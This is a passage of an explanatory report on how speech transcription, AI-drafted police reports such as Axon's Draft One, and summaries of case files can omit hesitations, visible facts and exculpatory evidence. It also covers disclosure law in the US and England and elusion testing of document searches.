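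The counts of comments suggest that this happened because listeners hardly noticed the short pauses, while a symbol on the page made readers notice them. Accurately marking a half-second pause makes a transcript more complete, but it also distorts the interview by giving the pause an emphasis it did not have in the room. One possible rule would be to mark only the pauses that a listener would notice, but two clips of one man in a mock interview are not enough to establish how long those are. Tompkinson and Haworth advise against recommending any such marks until there is more research.

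### What a transcript keeps that a report loses

A transcript still preserves far more than an officer's written account. In *Police Reports of Mock Suspect Interrogations* (Kassin, Kukucka and colleagues, 2017), 16 experienced officers each investigated a staged crime scene, questioned two innocent suspects and wrote a report. The researchers secretly recorded all 32 sessions and compared the reports with the recordings. The officers often left out their own tactics, understating how much they had confronted the suspects, tried to alarm them, hinted at leniency or cited false evidence.

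The researchers then gave 96 students a summary of the case, followed by a police report, a verbatim transcript or the audio of a session. Compared with students who read a transcript, those who read a report thought the suspect had been under less pressure and were more likely to judge an innocent suspect guilty. The researchers acknowledge that the interviews were short and that nothing serious depended on them. But unlike the Aston experiments, this one had a right answer, and reading a transcript brought students closer to it than reading a report did.

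CONCEPT Professional Training's *Examining the (In)accuracy of Police Reporting and Interrogation* quotes researchers who reject the idea that the words of an interview are enough. A transcript does not show whether the officers raised their voices, how many of them there were, or whether the suspect was in handcuffs. Software that drafts police reports from audio transcripts can lose information both when the audio is transcribed and when the report is drafted.

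### How speech recognition can score perfectly and lose the hesitation

British police have begun to consider software for transcribing interviews. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists possible uses of language models in policing, including transcribing and translating interviews with witnesses and victims and drafting statements from the transcripts. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried an AI transcription tool on calls but stopped using it, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026). That paper warns that accuracy can depend strongly on a victim's accent and on emotional states such as crying. It adds that officers are unlikely to correct the mistakes, because they won't remember the whole conversation and checking the audio takes too long.

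The standard measure of a speech recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. A tester compares the software's transcript with a reference transcript, usually one typed by a person, and counts the words that the software got wrong, left out or added:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ (words in the reference transcript)

*mu-bench* (2026), a multilingual test of transcription, points out that every error counts equally, regardless of its effect on the meaning. Before counting errors, testers usually apply text normalisation, which removes differences such as capital letters and punctuation from both transcripts. The most widely used program for this comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and in English it also removes fillers such as "um".

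Suppose the neighbour who gives Cole his alibi says, "He was, um, in my kitchen from nine to ten", pausing for six seconds after the "um". The reference transcript has ten words, or nine after normalisation removes the "um".

| Software's transcript | Word error rate before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| he was in my kitchen from nine to ten | 1/10 = 10% | 0/9 = 0% |
| he was not in my kitchen from nine to ten | 1/10 = 10% | 1/9 = 11% |

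Without normalisation, omitting the "um" counts as much as replacing it with "not", even though the "not" destroys the alibi. With normalisation, the transcript without the "um" gets a perfect score. The six-second silence doesn't affect any of the scores, because it isn't a word.

*AfriSwitch* (2026), a test of speech recognition for African languages, deletes fillers because both human transcribers and software write them down inconsistently, so a score that included them would measure transcription habits more than recognition. That makes sense for comparing two recognisers, but it means a developer who wants a low error rate gains nothing by keeping a witness's hesitations. Removing fillers can also delete real words. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) describes a normalisation program that treats "mm", the abbreviation for millimetre, as a filler.

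*UMAI* (Kim, 2026) found that a current speech recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, omitted most fillers ("uh" or "um") in two sets of recordings, each containing about 3,000 of them. It transcribed 22.9% of the fillers when a single speaker was reading conversations aloud, and only 6.6% in real meetings. Nearly all the fillers it did transcribe were correct.

The recogniser's internal values, however, contain much of what its transcript lacks. Kim built a small add-on that reads those values while the recogniser works and inserts the missing fillers without changing any other word. In the meetings, this raised the share of fillers captured from 6.6% to 74.0% and added 14% to the processing time. About 7% of the fillers in the resulting transcripts did not match the reference. In a police interview, some such errors would show a suspect hesitating when they had not.

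Whisper has no setting for keeping fillers, and *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) found that prompting it to include them often made it add words that nobody said. Training it to include them works better. In *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025), a version of Whisper trained on transcripts with carefully labelled fillers had a word error rate of 5.5%, about a tenth lower than a version trained on transcripts without fillers. Keeping hesitations therefore need not make the other words less accurate.

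Silent pauses should be easier to recover, because many recognisers already record when each stretch of speech starts and ends. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) used a dataset in which only 7% of Whisper's transcripts contained any filler, but recovered information about hesitation from the gaps between timestamps. Software could record pauses better than people do, since *An empirical investigation of pause notation* (2002) describes how human transcribers miss pauses that instruments detect.

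Someone still has to instruct the software to record pauses. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), which evaluates AI analysis of police recordings, instructs the systems to mark unclear and overlapping words, preserve negations and threats, and never guess a missing word from context. The format includes start and end times for each utterance, so a reader could work out the silence between a question and its answer, but it has no place for pauses within an utterance or for tone of voice.

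Fillers carry some information about what a speaker is doing. In *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026) trained six models to label utterances by function, such as answering a question or holding the floor. Deleting only "um", "uh" and "erm" from transcripts of meetings lowered the scores of all six models by 0.015 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. In call-centre conversations, it made almost no difference to most of the models tested. A police interview resembles a meeting in some respects and a call-centre conversation in others, so neither result settles how much an interview transcript loses when fillers are removed.

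### Would a record without demeanour be fairer?

People who try to spot lies from a speaker's demeanour usually do little better than chance, so a transcript that hides hesitation and tone might protect suspects from bad guesses. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe research in which people trained to detect deception were less accurate but more confident than untrained people. Experienced detectives who watched the same interviews were no more accurate than students, but were more confident and more likely to mistake a truthful person for a liar.

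The Aston participants' comments support this worry. Two people who listened to the same clip of the murder suspect did not trust her. One thought her constant use of "um" gave her time to think, while the other thought she sounded rehearsed because she hardly said "um" at all.

But readers still form an impression of the speaker from a transcript that leaves out demeanour. Deamer and colleagues argue that readers fill in what is missing from their own expectations, and their readers were more ready than the listeners to call the woman anxious or agitated. Eight of the 30 readers were more cautious than the rest, giving middling scores on questions such as credibility and commenting that they needed to hear her. In an English court, everyone then hears the transcript in the prosecutor's voice, which supplies the missing tone.

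The Aston experiments compared readers' judgments with listeners' but did not check either against the truth. They show that the format changes people's opinions, but not whether listeners are better judges. The case for preserving pauses and tone would be weak if their only use were to catch liars.

An experienced police interviewer told Haworth that when a suspect answers "no comment", he deliberately waits about ten seconds before the next question. A defence lawyer had complained that these silences were intimidating and oppressive, and the officer replied that they gave the suspect time to think. To decide between them, a court would need to know how long the silences were and how the officer sounded, but it would not have to guess whether anyone was lying. A transcript containing only the questions and "no comment" would be factually accurate but would omit those details.

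The simplest remedy is to let decision-makers hear the recording. Haworth recommends this for courts, and Tompkinson and Haworth call it a cautious but sound approach after their mixed results on detailed transcripts. Kassin et al. (2025) go further in their review of research on false confessions, recommending that police video every suspect interview in full, from a neutral camera angle. Neither recommendation helps much if a prosecutor, or an official deciding an asylum claim, only has time to read the transcript.

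The argument about lie detection has even less force in a psychiatric assessment, where the way a patient speaks is itself a finding. Clinicians record speech and affect (the emotion a patient visibly or audibly expresses) under separate headings from what the patient says. There is little direct evidence on how AI transcription affects these findings, but research on dementia gives some idea of the problem. *WhisperD* (2025) found that Whisper wrote nothing when a person with dementia spoke too quietly, and that it often merged a filler with the word after it, so that "uh distinct" became "staked". Even a recogniser that got every word right could turn slow, halting speech into fluent sentences. An AI scribe working from that transcript could accurately report that a patient denied feeling low, but it couldn't report that the patient took ten seconds to say so.

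## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some American police departments now use software that transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and drafts the officer's report from the transcript. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also dominates the body-camera market. Axon claims on its website that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026).

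A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to choose charges, and judges use it to decide whether the police had probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe that someone had committed a crime) and whether to hold the accused before trial. Kate Chatfield, who heads the California Public Defenders Association, said in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, expects AI drafting to matter most in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where the police investigate little and the two sides may negotiate a guilty plea based only on the report and the defendant's word.

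### From the recording to the signed report

To use Axon's Draft One, an officer selects a body-camera video. Software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual police report format. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that obtained police records and Axon's manuals, found in 2025 that Draft One did not process the video's images. The draft contains bracketed placeholders for details, which the officer can fill in or simply delete. After editing, the officer signs an acknowledgement that the report is consistent with their recollection and pastes the text into the department's records.

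| Stage | What it cannot carry | Why the report may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound from the camera | Gestures, injuries, distances, objects in someone's hand | They may be the grounds for a stop, a search or an arrest |
| Transcript | Tone, silence, whether a voice came from a television | They affect whether "yeah" was a confession, or whether someone freely agreed to a search |
| Language model's draft | What the officer saw, noticed and believed | Probable cause depends on what the officer knew at the time |
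| Officer's edits | Anything the officer forgot or never noticed | The prosecutor and judge may have no other account when they decide on charges, bail and pleas |
| Final report | Which words came from the software | The defence may want to challenge them |

Suppose an officer stops a car, sees the driver reach under the seat, says "Show me your hands" and searches the car. The audio contains the order but not the reach. A draft stating that the officer gave the order and then searched the car would be true, but it would omit the reason for the search, and a judge might find the search unlawful. If the driver had instead kept both hands on the wheel all along, the same draft would still be true, but it would omit that fact, which helps the driver, and the order would suggest that his hands had been out of sight.

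As an example of the trouble with transcripts, EFF describes a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. A model given only the words may treat this as agreement. Background sound also causes errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an incident in Utah where a film was playing and the draft report reportedly said the officer had turned into a frog. Any officer would delete that claim, but might not notice a line of dialogue from a crime drama.

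*Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, cites customers who said that Draft One did worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and noisy places. In pursuits and accidents, much of what matters is visible rather than audible.

### Slant without a false sentence

Stanley argues that a draft with no explicit errors could still subtly slant the account of events, perhaps without the officer noticing. The model might have absorbed biases from its training text or from police reports used to teach it the format. The developer's instructions could also slant the account. An Axon executive told prosecutors that the company turns off "all the creativity, so that it sticks to the facts", and then adds a "law enforcement layer" with instructions on what a good police report looks like,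 what to include and leave out, and when to ask the officer for more information.

Axon's answer addresses made-up details but hardly addresses slant, which can arise from how a model selects and arranges accurate facts. Stanley wants the instructions to the model about omissions to be made public, because outsiders cannot otherwise rule out an instruction to avoid portraying the officer as violating the Constitution. He has no evidence that Axon gives such an instruction, and he cites no slanted Draft One report. The *JANUS* experiments on institutional aims make his worry plausible, but their scenarios did not involve policing.

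Ferguson raises the related problem of gap-filling, in which the model supplies a factual or legal link that the recording lacks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found an example of a factual gap being filled when they generated police reports with three kinds of AI technology in 2025. In one assault case, the input indicated that the victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason, and the generated report stated that the victim had refused to go. This hallucination filled a gap in the source record, and it could make a prosecutor think the victim was unhurt or uncooperative.

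Axon's safeguards are mostly designed to make officers read the draft. A department can have Draft One insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, that the officer must find and remove. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use this feature. Even when an agency does use it, deleting the squirrel shows only that the officer read what was in the draft. The placeholders are more useful against omissions because they prompt the officer to add missing information, but the software has to predict what might be missing.

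Axon also set Draft One to exclude incidents involving felonies or arrests by default. Its executives said in 2024 that agencies were rapidly turning this restriction off, and that most agencies then using Draft One used it for every incident.

### The officer's recollection as separate evidence

The ACLU's main objection would apply even if every draft were accurate. Stanley treats the recording and the officer's memory as two pieces of evidence about the same event. The officer used senses other than hearing and judged whether someone seemed hostile or meek, frightened or bold. If the officer only touches up a summary of the recording, the court has the recording and a document derived from it.

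The recording can also contain things the officer did not know. Stanley gives the example of an officer who searches or arrests someone without probable cause, after which the AI picks up background speech that the officer never heard. If the draft reports that speech, checking it against the audio would confirm that the sentence is accurate. But a first-person narrative implies that the officer heard the speech and acted on it, so a judge could uphold a search that had no lawful basis when it took place.

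Ferguson also argues, as Stanley reports it, that having to write down the reasons for a stop or search reminds officers of the limits on their power, and that supervisors who read those reasons can spot officers who don't know the limits. On this view, a report is supposed to discipline the officer as well as inform the court, and even a perfectly complete machine draft would fail to discipline the officer. It is hard to say how much discipline the writing provides, particularly when officers use stock phrases.

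Stanley proposes that officers give their account before they see any recording or draft. They could dictate it, software could transcribe and lightly tidy it, and the department could keep the audio. The Federation of American Scientists likewise suggests that departments decide whether officers may see AI text before they write down their own observations. Dictation might also save time, since most people speak faster than they write.

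### What a summary does to a witness's memory

Stanley's argument assumes that reading a draft can change what an officer remembers. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) examined what AI systems leave out of video summaries, then tested this assumption with members of the public.

The study used two 25-second animated clips. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and meets the driver. The clips differ mainly in whether the junction has a stop sign or a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized each clip five times. The prompt specified at least 300 words of factual, neutral description with no speculation.

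Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the details the researchers had listed in advance as central. One summary stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 90% of these summaries contained inaccuracies about minor details, 65% contained critical inaccuracies and 60% added things that were not in the clip, so at most two of the 20 can have been factually accurate. The sample was also small, with one prompt and two clips, and the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was lightweight and already old. The study did not test Draft One, which worked from sound, and its result applies more directly to competing products that analyse video. Yael Eiger told Neuroscience News, in *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), that police departments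 might be using such tools without rigorous testing.

The memory experiment instead tested the effect of a single false detail. Adults in the United States watched one of the clips online and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. Some read a summary with the correct road sign, and others read one in which the researchers had deliberately swapped the sign. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original clip. The analysis covered 328 people.

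| Participants | Correct answer about the sign |
|---|---|
| Read the accurate summary | 83.6% |
| Read the misleading summary | 44.8% |
| Misleading summary, told that AI wrote it | 46.3% |
| Misleading summary, told that a person wrote it | 43.4% |

A gap as large as the one between the first two rows would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The small difference between the last two rows was not significant, so labeling the text as AI-written gave no detectable protection. Because everyone read a summary, the gap between the first two rows combines any harm from the misleading version with any help from the accurate one, and the experiment doesn't show how many people would have remembered the sign without one.

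The finding extends a long line of research, including a 1978 study in which Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave some of them misleading information about the same two signs. The information impaired memory more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it immediately after the slides. An officer who reads a draft during the same shift may therefore resist a false detail better than Sim's participants did. But officers also tend to rely on their reports when they testify months or years later, and they would then read a false detail shortly before they needed the memory.

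Sim and colleagues did not test whether people forget a collision when the summary leaves it out, but one result hints that they might not. Almost all participants (96.6%) remembered that the clip took place in daytime, although the summary did not mention it, as Khusainov (2026) points out in the Russian outlet *Medical Insider*. That detail was easy, and the test asked about it directly. Nobody asks an officer reading a draft whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, so the officer could remember that detail and still sign a report that omits it.

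### Can the officer who was there catch the errors?

The officer is better placed than anyone else in the system to add a gesture that the draft left out. A prosecutor who reads the report has no reason to suspect the omission, and a careful comparison with the audio transcript would not reveal it. But Draft One's acknowledgement asks the officer to check the report against a memory that the draft may already have altered. The officer can therefore miss a false detail as easily as an omission.

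The Carnegie Mellon team tested this kind of review more directly by asking experienced officers to correct prewritten reports containing hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when the police encountered him. The Federation of American Scientists, whose memo describes the work, stresses that this was a university exercise and that the officers had no training in editing AI text. The memo doesn't give separate figures for omissions, so it can't show whether they were harder to catch than false statements.

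Training might help, especially if it taught officers to ask what a draft lacks. The Federation suggests planting realistic errors in drafts to see which officers correct them, and notes that Axon's inserted sentences may be a poor test because they don't resemble the mistakes AI makes. To test for omissions, a department would have to remove a material fact from a draft and see whether the officer put it back.

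### Human-written reports have gaps too

An officer's unaided report is also incomplete. In the mock interrogations by Kassin and colleagues, officers often left out their own pressure tactics. Software working from the audio would at least have the officer's threats and promises in its transcript, so on that point its draft could well be fairer to the suspect than the officer's own account. Stanley accepts that people overlook things a camera records, sometimes very obvious ones.

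A fair comparison would have officers and software report the same incidents, then check both sets of reports against the video for facts that mattered to a charge or a defence. Existing research has mostly measured other things. A randomized controlled trial in one police department tested speed, and found that officers using AI wrote their reports no faster than officers working without it. The Carnegie Mellon team found that error rates differed between AI products and between types of report, but their memo gives no comparable rate for reports that officers wrote alone.

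Some departments have checked the AI-generated reports themselves. Boulder tried comparing them with video footage each month, and Oklahoma City compared them with officers' own reports. The Federation mentions both checks as possible models but doesn't give the results. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) complains that Axon's evidence is about making reports easier and doesn't suggest that they are any better.

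### What disappears with the first draft

At the time of EFF's investigation, Axon's Draft One discarded the original draft as soon as the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. American prosecutors must disclose exculpatory evidence to the defence, and a court might decide that this duty covers a first draft. Another Axon representative compared the software to a word processor, where nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report.

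The comparison works when officers revise their own sentences, but Draft One generates the text they edit. As EFF argues, the draft and the edited report are better thought of as two records.

After the draft is deleted, someone can still compare the final report with the recording, if it survives, and find, for example, that a driver's explanation is missing. But they can't tell whether the software dropped the explanation without the officer noticing or the software included it and the officer took it out. A developer would need to fix the first problem, while the second might be misconduct. Running the software again would not settle the matter, because a language model can produce a different draft each time and Axon may have changed the product since.

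Nobody can calculate how often the software omits a material fact, or how often officers restore one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found that Axon's logs recorded little more than whether an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. Some departments could not even list the reports that involved AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, said theirs were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required each one to include a disclosure that staff could search for.

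California changed the rules with a law known as SB 524, which the state enacted on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Its text, on FindLaw, requires police agencies to:

- state in each report that AI wrote all or part of it, and name the program;
- have the officer sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct;
- keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report;
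- keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it used.

Under the law, a draft also does not count as an officer's statement, which presumably makes it harder for a defence lawyer to treat a discarded draft as the officer's earlier version of events. EFF, which supported the bill, said the signed law would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts of a report came from the officer and which from the computer. While the bill was pending, EFF had concluded that Draft One could not comply as then designed.

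An auditor who has the recording, the first draft and the final report can measure what the software left out and what the officer then added or removed. The law does not expressly require agencies to keep the intermediate transcript, so the auditor may still have to work out whether a missing remark was lost in transcription or drafting. The Federation describes the required audit trail as covering later changes to the draft, but the statute requires it to identify only the user and the footage.

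According to the Federation, Utah requires less. Police agencies there must have a policy on which AI tools staff may use and for which tasks. A report written with AI must include a disclaimer describing the AI's role and a certification that the author checked the report for accuracy. The Federation mentions no duty to keep the first draft. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further than either state and refused to accept any police narrative produced with AI. In their memo, they cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

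The certifications in California and Utah require the officer to confirm that the report is accurate, but not that it includes every material fact. The officer who searched the car could therefore truthfully sign a report that omitted where the driver's hands were.

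## Exculpatory evidence and summaries of case files

Once an officer signs a report, whether or not software drafted it, the report joins a case file that may also hold witness statements, laboratory results, hours of video and the contents of several phones. The prosecution must search that file for exculpatory evidence, which tends to show that the accused is not guilty or is less culpable, and give it to the defence. Prosecutors who work from summaries will disclose only what the summaries lead them to, and the law makes little allowance for what they miss.

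### What prosecutors must disclose

In the United States, the prosecution's duty to disclose exculpatory evidence comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said his companion had killed the victim. The prosecutor showed Brady's lawyer several of the companion's statements but withheld the one in which the companion admitted the killing. The Supreme Court ruled that a prosecution violates due process if it suppresses evidence favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith.

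The Court held in *United States v. Bagley* (1985) that evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different had the defence received it. A probability is reasonable if it is enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the accused does not have to show that an acquittal was more likely than not, and courts weigh all the withheld evidence together. *Kyles* also makes prosecutors responsible for favourable evidence that the police knew about but never passed on. A prosecutor who never saw an alibi because software left it out of a summary would probably be in the same position as one who hid it.

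In England and Wales, section 3 of the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires the prosecutor to disclose any prosecution material the accused has not yet seen if it "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution case or of assisting the case for the accused. The duty continues until the verdict.

| | *Brady* and *Bagley* | The 1996 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there a reasonable probability, large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome, that the result would have been different? | Could this item reasonably be thought capable of helping the defence? |
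| When courts usually ask it | After a conviction | Before and during the trial |
| What they look at | All the withheld evidence together | Each item |

The English test is easier to meet. A witness's slightly inconsistent description of a jacket might pass it, yet matter too little in a strong case to be material under *Bagley*. The English test is also easier to apply before trial, when an American prosecutor using *Bagley* has to predict how one document would affect the trial. Some American states require more than *Brady* does. Texas, for example, opened most of the prosecution's file to the defence in 2013.

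English prosecutors already depend on summaries. A police disclosure officer prepares a schedule of the material that the prosecution does not plan to use, with a short description of each item. The code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires enough detail for the prosecutor to decide whether to inspect the item. An entry that reads "download of complainant's phone" is accurate but gives the prosecutor almost no basis for that decision.

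### The messages in the Liam Allan case

Liam Allan was a 22-year-old student charged with six counts of rape and six of sexual assault. He had spent almost two years on bail when his trial opened at Croydon Crown Court in December 2017. The police had downloaded the complainant's phone and told the prosecution that it held nothing to disclose. Jerry Hayes, a barrister who had taken over the prosecution shortly before the trial, had the download handed to the defence. It contained about 40,000 messages, and Allan's barrister, Julia Smart, read them overnight.

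In some of the messages, the complainant had asked Allan for casual sex and told friends that what happened was not against her will. The prosecution dropped the case. A joint review by the Metropolitan Police and the Crown Prosecution Service later blamed error, lack of challenge and lack of knowledge, and found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the messages.

Nobody used a language model in the Allan case, but it shows what a summary of a phone's messages would have to preserve. If 20 of the 40,000 messages decided the case, they would make up 0.05% of the download. A summary saying that the complainant wrote to friends about university, nights out and relationships could accurately describe nearly all the messages and still omit those 20. Software that gives each subject space in proportion to how often it comes up would tend to produce such a summary.

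### Evidence is exculpatory in relation to a defence

The messages helped Allan because he said the complainant had consented. If he had said he had never met her, the messages would have helped convict him. A reader can't tell from a document alone whether it is exculpatory, because that depends on what the accused says happened.

The shop burglary gives a simpler example. Suppose the police file on Cole contains three items, and Cole might run either of two defences.

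| Item in the file | Cole says he was not at the shop | Cole says the owner let him in |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's statement that he was in her kitchen from 9 to 10 p.m. | Gives him an alibi | Contradicts him |
| The owner's text to Cole that afternoon: "Come by at 9.30" | Suggests he was there | Supports him |
| The owner's insurance claim, dated the day before the burglary | Suggests someone staged the break-in | Suggests the owner staged it and wanted someone to blame |

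Software told to flag anything exculpatory would probably find the alibi, and perhaps the insurance claim, but it might well file the text message as evidence against Cole.

The order of events in an English case makes summaries harder to rely on. After the prosecutor makes initial disclosure, the accused in a Crown Court case must serve a defence statement setting out the nature of the defence and the facts in dispute. The prosecutor must then review the material again in light of that statement. Summaries made for the first review will lack whatever seemed irrelevant then, so the reviewer needs to return to the source record. American defendants generally don't have to reveal their defence before trial, apart from giving notice of certain defences such as an alibi, so a prosecutor there may have to imagine what the defence will be.

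Asking for a separate summary for each defence may help. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) includes German-language prompts that tell a model to summarize a court judgment as a lawyer whose client is in a similar position to one of the parties. The model has to pick out the arguments that would help that client, the facts behind them, and answers to what the other side would say. A disclosure officer could adapt these prompts, but the summaries would cover only the defences that somebody had thought of.

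### The Fisher review

In October 2023, the Home Secretary commissioned the barrister Jonathan Fisher to review disclosure. According to the London School of Economics (LSE), he noted in his preliminary findings that non-disclosure had played a key part in the Post Office scandal and in the imprisonment of Andrew Malkinson, who spent 17 years in custody for a rape he did not commit. Fisher's *Disclosure in the Digital Age*, published on 20 March 2025, made 45 recommendations. A digest by the law firm Peters & Peters, *Disclosure in the digital age* (2025), reports that he found the 1996 Act still fit for purpose but that its practical application urgently needed reform.

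Fisher recommended greater use of AI and standard training for disclosure officers. New Law Journal's *Disclosure recommendations for data-heavy cases* describes the "intensive disclosure regime" he also proposed for cases with very large amounts of data. Under this regime, the prosecution would give the court full details of any search technology it planned to use. The defence would identify the issues for trial, and a judge would hold a hearing on disclosure about four weeks later.

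This would deal with part of the problem in Cole's case, because the people running the search would know what the defence was. Details of the technology are less helpful on their own, because a judge may know which product the police used and how they set it up without knowing what it missed.

Fisher rejected the more radical option of giving the defence "the keys to the warehouse", meaning full access to the unfiltered data. The argument for full access is that the defence knows best what would help it. The Allan case seems to support this, since his barrister needed only a night with the messages. But a phone download can expose the private life of a complainant and of everyone who has written to her, and many defence lawyers would lack the time to read it. If a file holds millions of documents rather than thousands, full access may be of little use without good search software.

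Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a swift response to the report, according to LSE's *Dr Jonathan Fisher KC publishes report on improving disclosure* (2025). The law firm HSF Kramer said the Home Office aimed to respond later that year. The Ministry of Justice plans to use AI later in the process. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants* describes a trial of software that would analyse case material for Crown Court judges, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial. Such software can't make up for a failure of disclosure, because a message that the police downloaded but never passed on would not be in the material it analysed.

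### Measuring what a search missed

In *R v R* (2015), a case with several terabytes of data, the Court of Appeal accepted that English prosecutors could use search terms and sampling instead of reading everything. Lawyers in large civil cases often go further and use technology-assisted review. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) explains that in this method, lawyers mark documents as relevant by hand, and software trained on them finds similar ones in a much larger set.

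These lawyers use a standard test, called an elusion test, to estimate how much a search missed. They read a random sample of the documents that the software discarded.

Suppose the police hold 100,000 documents. The software retrieves 10,000 and discards the other 90,000. Reviewers find that 2,000 of the retrieved documents are relevant. They also read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones.

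- Elusion rate: 5 ÷ 1,500 = 0.33%
- Estimated relevant documents missed: 0.33% × 90,000 = 300
- Estimated recall: 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 300) = 87%

The estimate is rough because it depends on only five documents. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 100 to about 700, which puts recall between 74% and 95%. Even if the reviewers had found nothing relevant in the sample, the discarded pile could plausibly have held up to about 180 relevant documents.

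The test still improves on most evaluations of AI summaries, because someone checks the rejected material. It also takes much less work than reading all of that material.

### Why 87% recall doesn't settle the matter

Two searches of the same 100,000 documents can each find 2,000 relevant documents and miss 300, a recall of 87%, even though one finds the message that clears the accused and the other misses it. Weighting documents by importance would distinguish the two searches only if somebody already knew about the message.

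A random sample of the discarded documents is also unlikely to include a single decisive message. If reviewers sample 1,500 of the 90,000 documents, the chance of including it is one in 60. To have a 95% chance, they would have to read 85,500, which would defeat the purpose of the search.

The probability that the search found the decisive message may also be lower than 87%, because the software doesn't miss relevant documents at random. It is more likely to miss those that differ from the examples the lawyers marked. "Come by at 9.30" mentions neither a burglary nor a shop. If the lawyers trained the software on messages about the quarrel, it could find nearly all of those and miss that one. The reviewers who check the sample may make the same mistake, because they judge relevance by the same understanding of the case. If nobody has told them that Cole claims the owner let him in, they could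 read the message and count it as irrelevant, which would raise the estimated recall.

Reviewers can learn more from an elusion test if they read the missed documents as well as count them. If one of the five documents in the sample would help the defence, the search has failed, whatever its recall. In a civil dispute over money, a court may reasonably decide that finding the remaining 300 documents would cost more than they are worth. That decision is harder to defend in a criminal case, where one of them could keep someone out of prison.

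Summarizing the retrieved documents loses more facts. If the search finds 87% of the relevant documents and the summaries preserve 80% of the needed facts in them, about 70% of the needed facts reach the prosecutor, assuming they are spread evenly among the documents. An elusion test of the search would not detect the loss in the summaries. Someone would have to sample passages that the summaries left out, much as the doctors in the CREOLA study of clinical notes checked the transcript sentence by sentence.

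### A defence lawyer's search through 40 hours of video

AI can also help the defence find what others left out. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* describes a sexual assault case in Dane County, Wisconsin, that arose from a Tinder date in 2021. The defence lawyer, Jessa Nicholson Goetz, asked for body-camera footage after a colleague noticed discrepancies in how the lead investigator described his use of the camera. The police delivered 40 hours of video before the trial.

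Nicholson Goetz's team ran the footage through JusticeText, a program that transcribes recordings and marks up the text for lawyers. After reading only a few transcripts, she found a conversation between the investigator and the alleged victim. The investigator told the alleged victim he was trying to speak vaguely because "I don't want this on record." When the alleged victim later asked whether they were speaking in confidence, he answered that he wasn't going to put the conversation in the police reports.

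Nicholson Goetz's motion to dismiss relied on this exchange and on what she alleged was a habit of losing or destroying evidence, including footage from the night in question. Nothing in the transcripts directly proved that the accused man was innocent, but the judge dismissed the case and found that the investigator's actions had irreparably harmed the defence. Nicholson Goetz said that the trial would have gone ahead without JusticeText.

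The police reports could have been accurate in every sentence and still have omitted that conversation. An AI summary of the reports would have omitted it too. The software helped because it worked from the recordings, and because the lawyer used the transcript to find a passage in the footage rather than to replace the footage.

A defence lawyer also has an easier task than a prosecutor. She needs only one useful passage, and she loses a few minutes of viewing if a lead is false. A prosecutor has to find everything that meets the disclosure test, so a program that often finds something useful could be excellent for the defence but inadequate for disclosure. One successful search doesn't show how often such programs miss things. Devshi Mehrotra, a co-founder of JusticeText, says other lawyers have had serious felony cases dismissed after using it, but the article doesn't count the searches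 that missed something or found nothing.

### What judges may do with a summary

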